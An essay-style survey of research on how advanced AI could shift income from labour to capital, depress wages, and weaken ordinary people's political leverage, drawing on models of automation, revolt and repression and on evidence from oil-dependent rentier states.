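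A country that saves 12% of its income and grows by 3% a year ends up with capital worth four years' income. If growth slows to 2%, it ends up with six years' worth. The return on capital falls because capital is more plentiful. The economist Devesh Raval combines Piketty's equations with the production function to show that the size of the fall depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If capital's share of income was 30% to begin with, it rises to about 34% at an elasticity of 1.5 but falls to 20% at 0.5.

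Piketty adds that rich families save more of their income than others and earn higher returns, so their share of wealth keeps growing until a war, a depression or an heir who squanders the fortune interrupts it.

In December 2025 the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Capital in the 22nd Century*, which argues that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. They say accumulation used to correct itself because, as the rich built more factories, workers to staff them became scarcer, which raised wages and lowered the return on capital.

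They offer several kinds of evidence that capital has been a poor substitute for labour:

- A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that the elasticity is low, at least in the United States.
- Among countries with equally advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have a smaller capital share.
- Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input.
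- If machines could easily have replaced people, investment alone would have sustained growth, and better technology would have made growth accelerate. In the richest countries it has been roughly steady.

Piketty's main evidence for a high elasticity is that Britain and France had less capital relative to income in the middle of the twentieth century than before or since, and that capital's share was lower too. If the elasticity were low, capital's share should have been higher when capital was scarce. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those years.

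The amount of capital is also hard to measure. *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital* (Rognlie 2014) argues that rising prices caused much of the increase in measured capital relative to income, so Piketty was wrong to infer a high elasticity from it. *Piketty's Elasticity of Substitution* (Semieniuk 2017) objects that Piketty measured wealth, including land, rather than the capital used in production. Houses are a particular problem because they produce housing with very little labour (Solow 2016), so they reveal little about whether a factory can run without workers.

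Piketty's defenders still have a reasonable point. According to Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, the rate of profit has stayed near 5% a year despite large swings in the amount of capital, and few of Piketty's critics explain why. The long stability of labour's share in Britain and France also fits an elasticity close to 1 better than one far below it. But Trammell and Patel need only show that the elasticity has not been well above 1, and their evidence for that is strong.

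### From unequal ownership to growing inequality

Trammell and Patel expect capital accumulation to stop correcting inequality once AI and robots can do the work. A new factory would no longer need scarce workers, so building more factories would neither raise wages nor reduce the return on capital very much. Capital's share of income would approach 100%. They accept that wages might still be very high, but their argument is about inequality.

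In the first stage, incomes become as unequal as wealth. The Gini coefficient in the United States is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorer half of the population has about half its wealth in property, mostly homes, which don't help produce chips or robots and would gain less from automation than company shares. The richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares, the next 9% own 39%, and the poorer half own 1%.

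In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) similarly expect most income to go to the owners of computing hardware and robots, because AI software is easy to copy but needs hardware to run on. The ability to work is spread fairly evenly because everyone has exactly one brain, but a family can accumulate capital without limit.

In the second stage, the gap between rich and poor keeps growing. Suppose two families each own £1 million and earn 10% a year on it. If one saves 90% of that income and the other saves half, after 50 years the first has about £74 million and the second about £11 million. Today, new fortunes made by entrepreneurs and high earners partly offset this, but Trammell and Patel expect few people to make such fortunes once AI does the inventing and managing.

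Rich investors may also continue to earn higher returns. Many fast-growing companies are private and closed to small savers, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could exceed 0.95. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Income differences between countries might also last longer. Poor countries have grown quickly by importing equipment for workers who previously had little of it. If equipment can run without workers, a large, low-wage workforce attracts much less investment.

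Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share considerably but doubts that it will approach 100%. He says it could do so if machines became perfect substitutes for people, which he says would make labour worthless, or if capital grew without limit. But as the table above shows, perfect substitution alone leaves labour with a positive wage. Labour's share approaches zero only if capital also grows without limit.

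Capital keeps growing only while its returns cover its loss of value and compensate investors for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, new hardware has to produce at least 33% of its cost every year, however much hardware already exists. If returns fall below that level, capital stops growing, and its share of income might settle at 60 or 70%.

The 30% figure probably makes this condition look harder to meet than it is. Chips lose value quickly because newer ones do more for the same money, which also makes old chips cheaper to replace. Albrecht is right that capital's share could stop short of 100%, but inequality could still become extreme. If capital received 70% of income and all of it were as concentrated as publicly traded shares, the top 1% would receive at least 38% of national income from capital alone.

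Trammell and Patel propose a global tax on capital as the remedy, which Albrecht thinks would reduce investment and therefore wages.

### While some tasks still need people

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) studies wages on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can. In the model, producing anything requires many tasks, and doing more of one can't easily make up for doing less of another. Machines first take over the tasks that need the least computing power.

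As in Acemoglu and Restrepo's account, a productivity effect raises wages while a displacement effect lowers them, because displaced workers crowd into the remaining human tasks. Eventually so few human tasks remain that some people have to compete directly with machines, and everyone's wage falls to what an equivalent amount of capital earns.

Wages can fall suddenly. In one example with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise for years until machines do a little over 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85% before machines reach 91%.

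Investment can delay or prevent a collapse if it keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | How quickly machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise with output, by about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
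| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some tasks always remain | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

With Korinek and Suh's starting values, wages after a collapse are about 64% lower than at the beginning. In the 20-year scenario, output grows by 18% a year after the collapse, but the income goes to owners of capital.

The burst scenario is the biggest problem for optimists, because wages collapse even though machines never learn to do everything. They collapse because investment cannot keep up with automation. In the 20-year scenario, a government could avoid the collapse by slowing automation from year 14, but the economy would eventually produce only a small fraction of what it could have.

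These results assume that all workers are alike. When Korinek and Suh let skills vary, wages keep rising for the shrinking group of workers who can still do tasks that machines cannot, while everyone else's wage falls to the cost of having a machine do the same work.

Whether wages recover depends on whether some essential tasks will always need people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that some things people find easy, such as walking over rough ground, are very hard for machines. If machines can never do one essential physical task, the economy will always need human labour, however much computing power it has. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the lasting human task will be checking AI's work and taking responsibility for it.

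A task of this kind would protect most workers only if they could learn to do it. If the last essential human job were repairing roofs, an accountant with a bad back would gain nothing from roofers' high pay. There would also have to be enough of this work. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that total pay survives only if technology makes the remaining human tasks more valuable quickly enough to offset the loss of the others.

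### If machines can do everything

Suppose the baker earns £15 an hour, and a machine that can do everything she does costs £5 an hour, including power and repairs. Unless customers care who makes their bread, no bakery will pay her more than £5 an hour. Under full automation, retraining would not free her from this limit, because machines can do every other job too. Her wage in any job cannot stay above the cost of a machine that does the same work.

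The same reasoning explains why her wage does not fall to zero. If she works for £5, the machine can do other work worth £5. Machines might also make food and housing so cheap that £5 buys more than £15 did.

Restrepo's (2025) economic model in *We Won't be Missed* has two main assumptions, that AI can eventually do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power and that total computing power grows without limit. The model divides work into bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't have to expand and might include live performance or hospitality.

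AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human, but only because it pays too little to be worth automating. For both kinds of work, the wage cannot exceed the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker.

Suppose each unit of computing power produces £20,000 of output a year, and replacing a worker takes two units. A worker then earns £40,000.

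| | Early on | Much later |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 100 |
| Units of computing power | 100 | 10,000 |
| Total income | £6 million | £204 million |
| Wage | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| Labour share | 67% | 2% |

Nobody's pay has fallen, but nearly all the growth has gone to the computers' owners. If AI also does scientific research, as in Restrepo's second model, each unit of computing power becomes more productive over time. Wages then rise, although labour's share still approaches zero.

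Restrepo also proves that total wages cannot end up lower than they were before AI. If they were lower, a group of workers could move to a place without AI, produce as they used to and earn their old wages. Individual workers may still lose, especially those with rare skills, because their pay drops at once when AI can do the last task that only they could do.

This proof is less reassuring than it sounds, because the earlier economy it uses for comparison has no computing power. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers earn the same under full automation as they would if machines did nothing, but they earn far more when machines do some tasks and people are needed for the rest. Today's workers are in that partly automated economy, so their wages could fall a great deal without contradicting Restrepo's result. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, likewise doubt that moving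 from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers.

They also question whether computing power will keep growing so quickly. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance slowed from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–18, although in AI, better algorithms have made up for much of the slowdown. Slower growth in computing power would delay Restrepo's outcome and give people more time to adjust.

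### If land and energy are scarce

The workers who leave for a place without AI need land. If AI companies want the same land for data centres and solar panels, the workers may not be able to afford it, and Restrepo accepts that his proof then fails. He expects the damage to be limited because AI would also help produce more energy and use land better.

Matthew Barnett is more pessimistic. His *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) treats AI systems as an enormous addition to the workforce. If companies can add AI workers much faster than they can build factories, railways and power lines, each worker has less equipment and produces less, so wages fall. The shortage of equipment might be temporary, because AI workers could also build factories and invent better technology.

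Barnett thinks the lasting problem is that nobody can make more land and that energy is ultimately limited. In his formula, output depends on labour, capital and land. When labour and capital grow together but land does not, each worker has less land to work with and adds less to output, as in Europe before the Black Death.

The size of the effect depends on the share of the economy's income that goes to natural resources, which Trammell and Patel put at about 5%. At 5%, Barnett's formula implies that a tenfold increase in both labour and capital would reduce wages by 11%, and a millionfold increase would halve them. Better technology could easily offset these losses. But the formula assumes the resource share stays fixed. If nothing can replace land or energy, their share would rise as they became scarcer, and wages would fall much further.

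Korinek and Suh find that scarce resources can lower wages even when some tasks always need people. They repeat their business-as-usual scenario with a fixed supply of minerals or land that receives 10% of income. Wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarce. This version leaves out other technological improvements, which could delay the fall in wages.

Before the industrial revolution, wages could not stay below the cost of food for long, because people starved and labour became scarcer. AI workers remove that limit because they need energy rather than food. If they need less of it than a person does, they can keep working for wages too low for a person to live on.

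Barnett's forecast therefore requires AI that can replace people in every job, essential resources that stay scarce, and technological progress that eventually slows. He argues that progress must slow at some point, since growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reason to expect an eventual limit, but it does not show that the limit is near. He guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125.

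A common objection is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Even if AI is better at every job, both sides gain when people do the work in which they are least far behind. Barnett, whose forecast is about pay rather than unemployment, replies that comparative advantage guarantees people some work but not a wage they can live on. He also expects many people to live comfortably on investments, government benefits or charity.

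### Work that customers want people to do

In all these models, the outlook for labour is less bleak if customers care whether a human does the work. The technology analyst Ben Thompson makes this argument in reply to Trammell and Patel in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He expects people to keep preferring human artists, podcasters and lovers, and thinks cheap AI art will make human art more valuable. He also points out that farming employed 81% of American workers in 1810 and about 1% two centuries later, while new and better-paid jobs appeared.

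The history of farming is weak evidence here, because the new jobs were ones that machines could not do. His point about preferences is stronger, because a machine's performance would still not be a human one, however much AI improved. Neil Thompson and colleagues, in their comments on Restrepo's model, give the example of sport, where human effort is a large part of what spectators pay to see.

Even a modest preference for services provided by people could support wages in a rich economy. Suppose total income grows from 100 to 1,000 while labour's share falls from 60% to 10%, with all of that 10% earned from such services. Total pay rises from 60 to 100, so the average worker earns two-thirds more.

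This will last only if customers keep spending a steady share of their income on human work. Restrepo doubts they will. Someone who prefers a human therapist today might change their mind if an AI were available at any hour, knew them perfectly and never got tired. Korinek and Suh think some jobs, such as those of judges and priests, could stay human by law or custom, and that wages would keep growing if there were enough of these jobs. But they add that customers may eventually be unable to tell a robot from a person.

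Spending on human services also depends on ownership. If most income goes to a few families who save nearly all of it, as Trammell and Patel expect, those families will spend little on concerts or haircuts. The money that is spent may also go to a few performers. A popular podcaster can reach millions, but a nurse or a hairdresser can serve only a few people a day, so personal services would probably support many more jobs than entertainment.

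The table gives the conditions under which wages would rise, stagnate or collapse.

| Conditions | Wages | Labour share | Model or argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some essential tasks always need people, and investment keeps up with automation | Rise | Remains substantial | Korinek and Suh |
| Some tasks need people, but automation outpaces investment | Collapse, then recover if investment catches up | Falls, then may recover | Korinek and Suh |
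| Machines can do everything, computing power is the only other scarce input, and technology stops improving | Stagnate at the cost of replacing a worker, possibly far below today's pay | Approaches zero | Restrepo |
| As above, but AI research keeps making computing power more productive | Rise, possibly after an initial fall | Approaches zero | Restrepo |
| Machines can do everything, land or energy is scarce, and technological progress slows | Collapse, possibly below subsistence | Falls to a very low level | Barnett |
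| Machines can do everything, but customers spend a steady share of a growing income on human work | Rise with total income | Settles near that share | Stratechery |

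## How cheaper substitutes for people could weaken their political power

People could grow richer because of AI and still lose influence over their government. A family that lives comfortably on a state payment has little to bargain with if ministers decide to halve it.

Over the past two centuries, ordinary people had several kinds of power over elites. They could strike, and employers needed many of them to have some education. Governments needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. As a last resort, they could rebel. AI would have to remove each kind of power in a different way, so they are unlikely to all disappear at once.

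### What AI would have to replace

A strike fails when the employer can hold out longer than the strikers, which it can do even with replacements who are worse at the job. When almost 13,000 American air traffic controllers walked out in August 1981, the government dismissed more than 11,000 of them and kept most flights going with supervisors, military controllers and staff who had not joined the strike. An AI system that did an insurance office's work slowly and with mistakes could let the company outlast a strike long before the company would want to rely on it permanently.

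Office workers would therefore probably be the first to lose the power to strike, though few of them use it much. Dockers, electricians and nurses should keep it for longer, because robots are much less advanced than AI systems that work on a computer. In October 2024 about 45,000 American dockers closed the ports from Maine to Texas for three days and won a pay rise of 62% over six years. Their new contract also restricted automation in the ports.

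Automation can weaken unions even when employers don't use it to break strikes. *Unions and robots* (Balcázar, 2022) found that as American companies adopted more robots between 2004 and 2014, union membership fell and organised labour lost political influence. Balcázar argues that robots made skilled workers more productive, so they gave up more when they spent time on union activity.

The power to stop work could also pass to AI companies. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, suggests that a company whose systems ran much of a country's economy could cut off access to them, which would have the same effect as a national strike.

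Carvalho also thinks elites would have reason to undo public education once AI could do graduates' work more cheaply. But schools have always served other purposes besides meeting employers' needs. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan has found that many states expanded primary schooling before they became democracies, often after a civil war, to teach children to obey. A government might still want schools for that purpose, and parents would still want somewhere to send their children.

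Taxes would take longer to change. Rich countries get roughly half their revenue from personal income tax and social security contributions, most of which come out of pay. Taxes on company profits supplied only 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, according to *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025). A government that depends on taxing people's pay has a reason to keep them healthy, employed and willing to declare their income.

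Governments would lose this reason to look after their citizens only if AI moved income from wages to profits and governments learned to tax the profits. If income moved but governments could not tax the profits, they would run short of money and depend more than ever on their remaining high earners. *Position* (2026) argues that governments should introduce a tax on the use of AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. But such a tax would itself make governments less dependent on their citizens' work.

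Rich countries had largely stopped relying on mass armies before AI was a factor. Britain, the United States, France and Germany have all ended conscription and are still democracies, so losing this one source of power was evidently not enough to make people lose the vote.

The ability to rebel would be the hardest part of people's political power to remove completely, because machines would have to watch, arrest and if necessary kill people without the cooperation of large numbers of police and soldiers. Until machines could do that, people who had lost their power at work could still threaten a government by rebelling.

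### The main versions of the argument

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2021 that democracy may suit only the period between industrialisation and automation. Nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years, and the democracies of ancient Greece lasted only a couple of centuries.

Garfinkel explains the modern exception with Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, in which industrialists had less reason than landowners to resist democracy. Landowners had much to fear from it, because voters could easily divide up an estate. A car factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrialists also gained from an educated workforce, and they had more reason to fear urban crowds and armed conscripts, which made refusing democracy riskier for them.

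Automation would reverse both changes. Many people would live on welfare payments and might vote for much larger ones, while machines could put down protests. Garfinkel has little confidence in any theory of democracy, but he thinks the long record of dictatorship is itself a reason for pessimism.

Drago and Laine focus more on how governments and companies spend their money. In their view, states build schools and companies offer generous pay because they get a return on it. If AI gave a better return, both would invest in AI instead, and ordinary people would gradually lose the means to make demands, even if elections continued.

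Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist such incentives for a long time. But they think competition between countries would weaken this resistance, because a state that spent heavily on people who added nothing to its strength would fall behind one that bought more computers. This conclusion seems hasty, since rich countries spend enormous sums on pensioners, who add little to military or economic strength, and have not fallen behind countries that neglect their old people.

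Both versions assume that some group of people stays in charge. Lee Drutman and Yascha Mounk assumed the same in an early statement of the argument, *When the Robots Rise* (The National Interest, 2016), where they wrote that robots were more likely to serve "a narrow elite of human masters" than to rebel. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues doubt that even the elite would keep control.

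One argument is that economies and governments have served people reasonably well because people control them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they can't function without people. AI would remove the need for people, which would also weaken their deliberate control. A company whose managers checked every decision would lose business to one that let AI decide, and a government that left decisions to people would fear falling behind faster rivals. Ministers might still sign the laws, but AI systems would draft them, explain them and predict their effects. An owner who had replaced the staff with AI could come under pressure to replace the managers, and eventually to let AI make the owner's decisions too.

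Kulveit and colleagues also think that sharing out the income from AI could weaken people's political power. If the state became the main source of everyone's income, it would no longer need their taxes, but they would depend on its payments. Their claim that elites would lose control has the least evidence. A minister who relies on AI advice can still reject it, and no one knows how often the disadvantages of doing so would be too great.

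von Knebel, who reviewed the research on all these theories, asks why democracies lasted as well as why they began. He finds that they tended to do better than dictatorships in three ways: they grew faster, won more of their wars and made better use of information. He cites an estimate that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20%. If AI did the inventing and the fighting, dictatorships might catch up.

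He thinks democracies are most likely to lose their advantage in using information. Soviet planners could not process enough information to run an economy, and AI might let future planners do so. But Soviet planners also struggled because factory managers lied to them and officials were afraid to report bad news. Even with a faster computer, they would still have been working from false reports.

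### A model of revolt under automation

*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) adds automation to a model of revolution like the one used to explain why elites extended the vote to more people.

1. Companies give machines the tasks that machines can do more cheaply, which raises capital's share of income.
2. Some workers get a chance to rebel. Each has to guess how many others will join, because a revolt with too few people fails.
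3. Workers who rebel give up their wages. If they win, they take the income from capital and the owners get nothing.
4. If rebelling costs nothing except the lost wage, the chance that the government survives is *s*/(β(1 − *s*)), where *s* is the labour share and β measures how attractive the rewards of a successful revolt are.

If β is 3 and workers receive 70% of income, the government has a 78% chance of surviving. If automation cuts their share to 60%, the chance falls to 50%, and with a 50% share it is 33%. No real government is this fragile, but the example shows how automation raises the danger by leaving workers with less to lose and more to gain from rebelling.

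Each company ignores this danger because its own machines barely affect it. A government that acted only for the owners would therefore want to slow automation down. If it had no other way to prevent a revolt, it would choose the amount of automation that maximised total wages, because the owners' expected income (their income multiplied by their chance of keeping it) equals total wages divided by β. Rulers have sometimes behaved like this. The Roman emperor Vespasian is said to have rewarded an engineer who invented a cheap way to move heavy columns, but refused to use the invention because the poor needed the work.

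The government can also tax the owners to pay for public services, or spend money on repression. The table compares these choices in a fully automated economy with an income of 100, using values from one of Acemoglu and colleagues' illustrations.

| | Public services | Repression |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to owners | 50 | 65 |
| What owners keep if they survive | 50 | 35 |
| Chance that they survive | 62% | 95% |
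| Owners' expected income | 31 | 33 |

The owners choose repression even though it costs more than public services would. The example already favours public services, because it treats each pound spent on them as worth £4 of wages to workers.

The result depends on how reliable force is. If repression failed 15% of the time instead of 5%, the owners' expected payoff would be about 30, and they would prefer to pay for services. If AI cut the cost of repression from 65 to 20, their expected payoff would be 76 at the 5% failure rate, and they would choose repression even if it failed 60% of the time.

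Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that repression is equally reliable however poor and angry workers become. This is the most important assumption, and it is hard to believe when the soldiers are workers' sons and daughters, but it would be much easier to believe if machines replaced them.

In the model, the government eventually chooses repression unless the threat of revolt is very weak. This is because public services have to become more generous as capital's share of income rises, while repression takes the same fraction of income. A government may therefore begin by providing public services and switch to repression once the economy has enough capital. Letting companies invent new tasks for people does not change this. If the country starts as a democracy, the owners of capital eventually gain more from supporting a coup than from paying the taxes that voters choose.

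In another model, from *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), elites always give people just enough that revolt isn't worthwhile, so no revolution ever happens. If AI made revolt harder in such a country, the elite could give people less without any visible conflict, so the absence of unrest would not show that people had kept their power.

### Soldiers and police who refuse orders

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence between 1900 and 2006. They found that 53% of the mainly peaceful campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. In about half of the successful peaceful campaigns, members of the security forces changed sides, and they were more likely to do so when crowds were large. Some of these defectors were probably leaving a government that was about to fall anyway, so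 that share exaggerates how often defections decided the outcome.

Individual cases are more convincing. In February 1986, Philippine troops with tanks refused to attack hundreds of thousands of unarmed people in Manila, and President Ferdinand Marcos fled within days. In August 2024, Bangladesh's generals decided that their soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina left the country the next day.

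A lone soldier who refuses orders can expect prison or worse, but if a whole regiment refuses, there may be nobody left to punish it. Large crowds make mass refusal more likely, partly because soldiers may know people in them.

Rulers understand this and look for soldiers who will obey. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing and went to prison for it. The government used other units, many from distant provinces, and they killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. Bahrain's royal family had long recruited police from Pakistan and other countries, and during mass protests in 2011 it also brought in Saudi troops. Its security forces stayed loyal, and the protests failed.

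Autonomous weapons would take this much further, because they have no relatives in the crowd and their obedience does not depend on whether others refuse. The government would still need technicians, suppliers and commanders, but it might have to keep only a few thousand people loyal instead of several hundred thousand, and it could pay them very well. Boix mentions the possibility of a completely "robotized" police force. No country is close to having one, and the drones armies now use are better at destroying targets than at searching houses or making arrests.

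AI systems might refuse orders too. In guidelines published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But this protection depends on who trains the model. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the department could buy AI from other companies.

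Dictators may also find machines less dependable than they hope. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because AI agents feel no loyalty and the state cannot frighten them with punishment. It also predicts that more citizens will become unemployed and resentful. Unreliable machines would be a problem for a dictator but would not necessarily help anyone else, since a security system that did not respond to its commander might not respond to the public either.

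### Surveillance

Watching a population used to take many people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informants in a country of 16 million. AI can search messages, recognise faces and follow people's movements with far fewer staff. Boix reports that China had 176 million surveillance cameras by 2017.

He also explains why better information lets a dictator repress people with fewer resources. A dictator does not know who sincerely supports him and who is only pretending. If he can identify the organisers of a protest, he can arrest a few of them quietly. Arresting people at random takes more resources and makes new enemies.

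There is some evidence that facial recognition helps governments suppress unrest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and three other economists found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after protests, and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

Modern surveillance would be more useful to a government before a mass protest than during one, when knowing who the opposition is may not be enough. The Stasi knew a great deal about East Germany's dissidents, but on 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig and the authorities decided not to use force. If soldiers tend to refuse orders when a crowd is very large, a government that uses surveillance to keep crowds small can rely on human soldiers for longer. Surveillance could therefore make revolt much harder well before any army is automated.

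Technology can help rebels too. Von Knebel discusses a forecast that autonomous weapons will become widely available to groups outside government within two decades, which could give rulers a new reason to make concessions. In Myanmar, rebels used cheap commercial drones to capture many army positions after the 2021 coup. The army then obtained drones and jamming equipment and recovered some ground. Cheap weapons may give rebels only a temporary advantage over a government that can buy more of them.

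### Whether the theories of democracy are right

All these predictions rely on disputed explanations of why elites shared power. If elites extended the vote mainly because parties were competing for supporters, or because people's ideas about fairness had changed, AI might weaken people's political power less. Von Knebel, who doubts the theory that elites shared power because they feared revolt, also warns that modern democracy is too recent to provide much data.

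The conditions that helped create democracy may also not be necessary to keep it. A much smaller share of American workers belong to unions than in the 1950s, and people without work still vote. But no democracy has lost strikes, wage taxes, human soldiers and the need for educated workers all within a few decades. The survival of democracies that lost one or two of these is only weak evidence about what would happen if they lost all four.

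### Why Boix expects rich democracies to adapt

In 2021, Boix thought democracy was unlikely to collapse in rich countries. He counted 69 cases between 1800 and 2007 in which a democracy became a dictatorship. Half were in countries with an income below $2,500 per person, and none were in countries above $10,000. He suggested that very rich people mind taxes less because an extra dollar matters little to them.

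He also expects elections to correct the damage. If AI put large numbers of voters out of work, politicians who ignored them would lose office. Their successors could pay for retraining, redistribute income or slow the technology down. He calls this "re-equilibration" and thinks it could fail if the shock came too suddenly.

Boix is much less hopeful about poorer countries. Their factories attract investment because wages are low, and companies with robots could move production back to Europe or North America. Governments in poorer countries would have less money to help people who lost their jobs, and dictatorships would face no pressure from elections to help them.

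His income threshold may not be a reliable guide. V-Dem, a research project that rates countries' political systems, concluded in 2020 that Hungary was no longer a democracy, although its income per person was well above the threshold. More importantly, most income in almost all rich democracies has come from work. An automated country could have a very high average income while most of its people owned little and earned nothing, and the historical data include few such cases outside the oil states.

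Elections also protect people only if politicians answer to voters rather than donors. Boix reports that the richest 0.01% of American households gave 10 to 15% of the money for federal election campaigns until the early 1990s, and 40% in 2012. Owners of AI companies could become much richer than those donors were.

Boix's conclusion differs from that of Acemoglu and colleagues largely because they make different assumptions about rich people. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the owners want an extra pound just as much when they have a billion as when they have a thousand, so growth never makes them more willing to share. If Boix is right that they care less about extra money as they get richer, they could eventually prefer paying for everyone's comfort to the risks of a coup. Some very rich people give most of their money away, but others spend heavily to keep their taxes down.

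### Displaced professionals

Peter Turchin, who studies why societies break down, thinks AI will make rebellion more likely over the next decade or so. He compares workers with horses, whose number in the United States fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960 as cars and tractors replaced them. The horses could do nothing about it. American men without degrees have also lost ground since the 1970s. They could vote for politicians who promised to overturn the system, but in his view they lacked the leaders and organisation to do much more.

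AI threatens the jobs of people with degrees, who tend to have the skills and contacts to organise. Turchin is most worried about young lawyers. Several revolutionary leaders trained as lawyers, including Robespierre, Lenin and Castro. The number of lawyers per thousand Americans rose from 1.5 in 1970 to 4 in 2010, and many new graduates already had large debts and modest salaries. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work.

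A list of famous revolutionaries proves little, because many lawyers have also worked quietly for governments and banks. But the order in which Turchin expects people to lose their jobs fits the early evidence fairly well. In American payroll data, young people in office jobs such as programming lost work first.

Professionals who lead a revolt may want power mainly for themselves. The Bolsheviks' leaders were mostly educated, and Russian workers lost their independent unions under them. Displaced professionals could also use their skills to win elections or found new unions, which would help other workers more. Either way, they would have a better chance early on, while dockers could still close the ports and police officers might still hesitate to arrest their own unemployed children.

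## What oil states show about governments that do not depend on workers

Some governments already rely mainly on income that few of their citizens help to produce. Political scientists call their countries rentier states. Many specialists on the Middle East use the economist Hazem Beblawi's definition, in which the money comes from abroad, goes directly to the government and takes only a few people to generate. Oil money usually meets all three conditions.

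Rentier states are the closest existing test of the argument that AI would weaken people's political power, because an oil government can manage without most of its citizens' taxes and many of their skills. Countries that ended conscription or lost most of their union members still needed taxpayers. Drago and Laine therefore use oil states as their model for governments that no longer gain from investing in people.

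### How oil money replaces taxpayers

Suppose a government collects $5 billion a year, nearly all from taxes on pay and shopping. If it teaches people to read and treats their illnesses, they earn more and it collects more. If it makes them angry, they may hide their income or demand a say in how it spends the money. Then a company finds an oil field where 5,000 people can pump $20 billion worth of oil a year. The government can now abolish income tax. Better schools would add little to its revenue, and educated people might be harder to rule.

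Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, adds that governments use oil money to win support through subsidies and government jobs, and to pay for soldiers and police. He tested oil's effect on democracy in 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, allowing for differences in income, religion and earlier levels of democracy. A country that relied on oil exports as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points on a ten-point democracy scale.

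Exports of metals and ores had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This difference is the most relevant result for AI because farming employs far more people per dollar of exports than mining does. But employment may not explain the difference, since the money from crops also goes to farmers and traders instead of directly to the government.

The evidence for the role of taxes is weaker than the theory suggests. Countries that raised more of their revenue by taxing people and companies were more democratic, but accounting for this reduced oil's apparent effect on democracy by only 17%.

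### Whether oil keeps dictators in power

Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there, so someone comparing it with Denmark may attribute to oil a political difference that already existed. One solution is to compare each country only with itself over time. Ross mentions in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil disappeared.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made the same kind of comparison with data going back to 1800. Of the 53 countries they studied that relied on oil or minerals, only eight seemed to become less democratic as their reliance grew, while 19 seemed to become more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo also found no harmful effect on democracy in statistical models covering up to 163 countries.

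*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. The table gives a country's chance of becoming a democracy in any one year. Oil production is in 2007 dollars per person.

| Yearly oil production | 1940–1980 | 1981–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 | 1.67% | 3.70% |
| Over $100 | 1.74% | 1.56% |
| Over $500 | 1.90% | 0.74% |

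At the later rates, a dictatorship with little oil would have about a 53% chance of becoming a democracy within 20 years, and a major producer about a 14% chance. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil changed much more. Haber and Menaldo found no resource curse when they looked at oil states alone because that left out this comparison.

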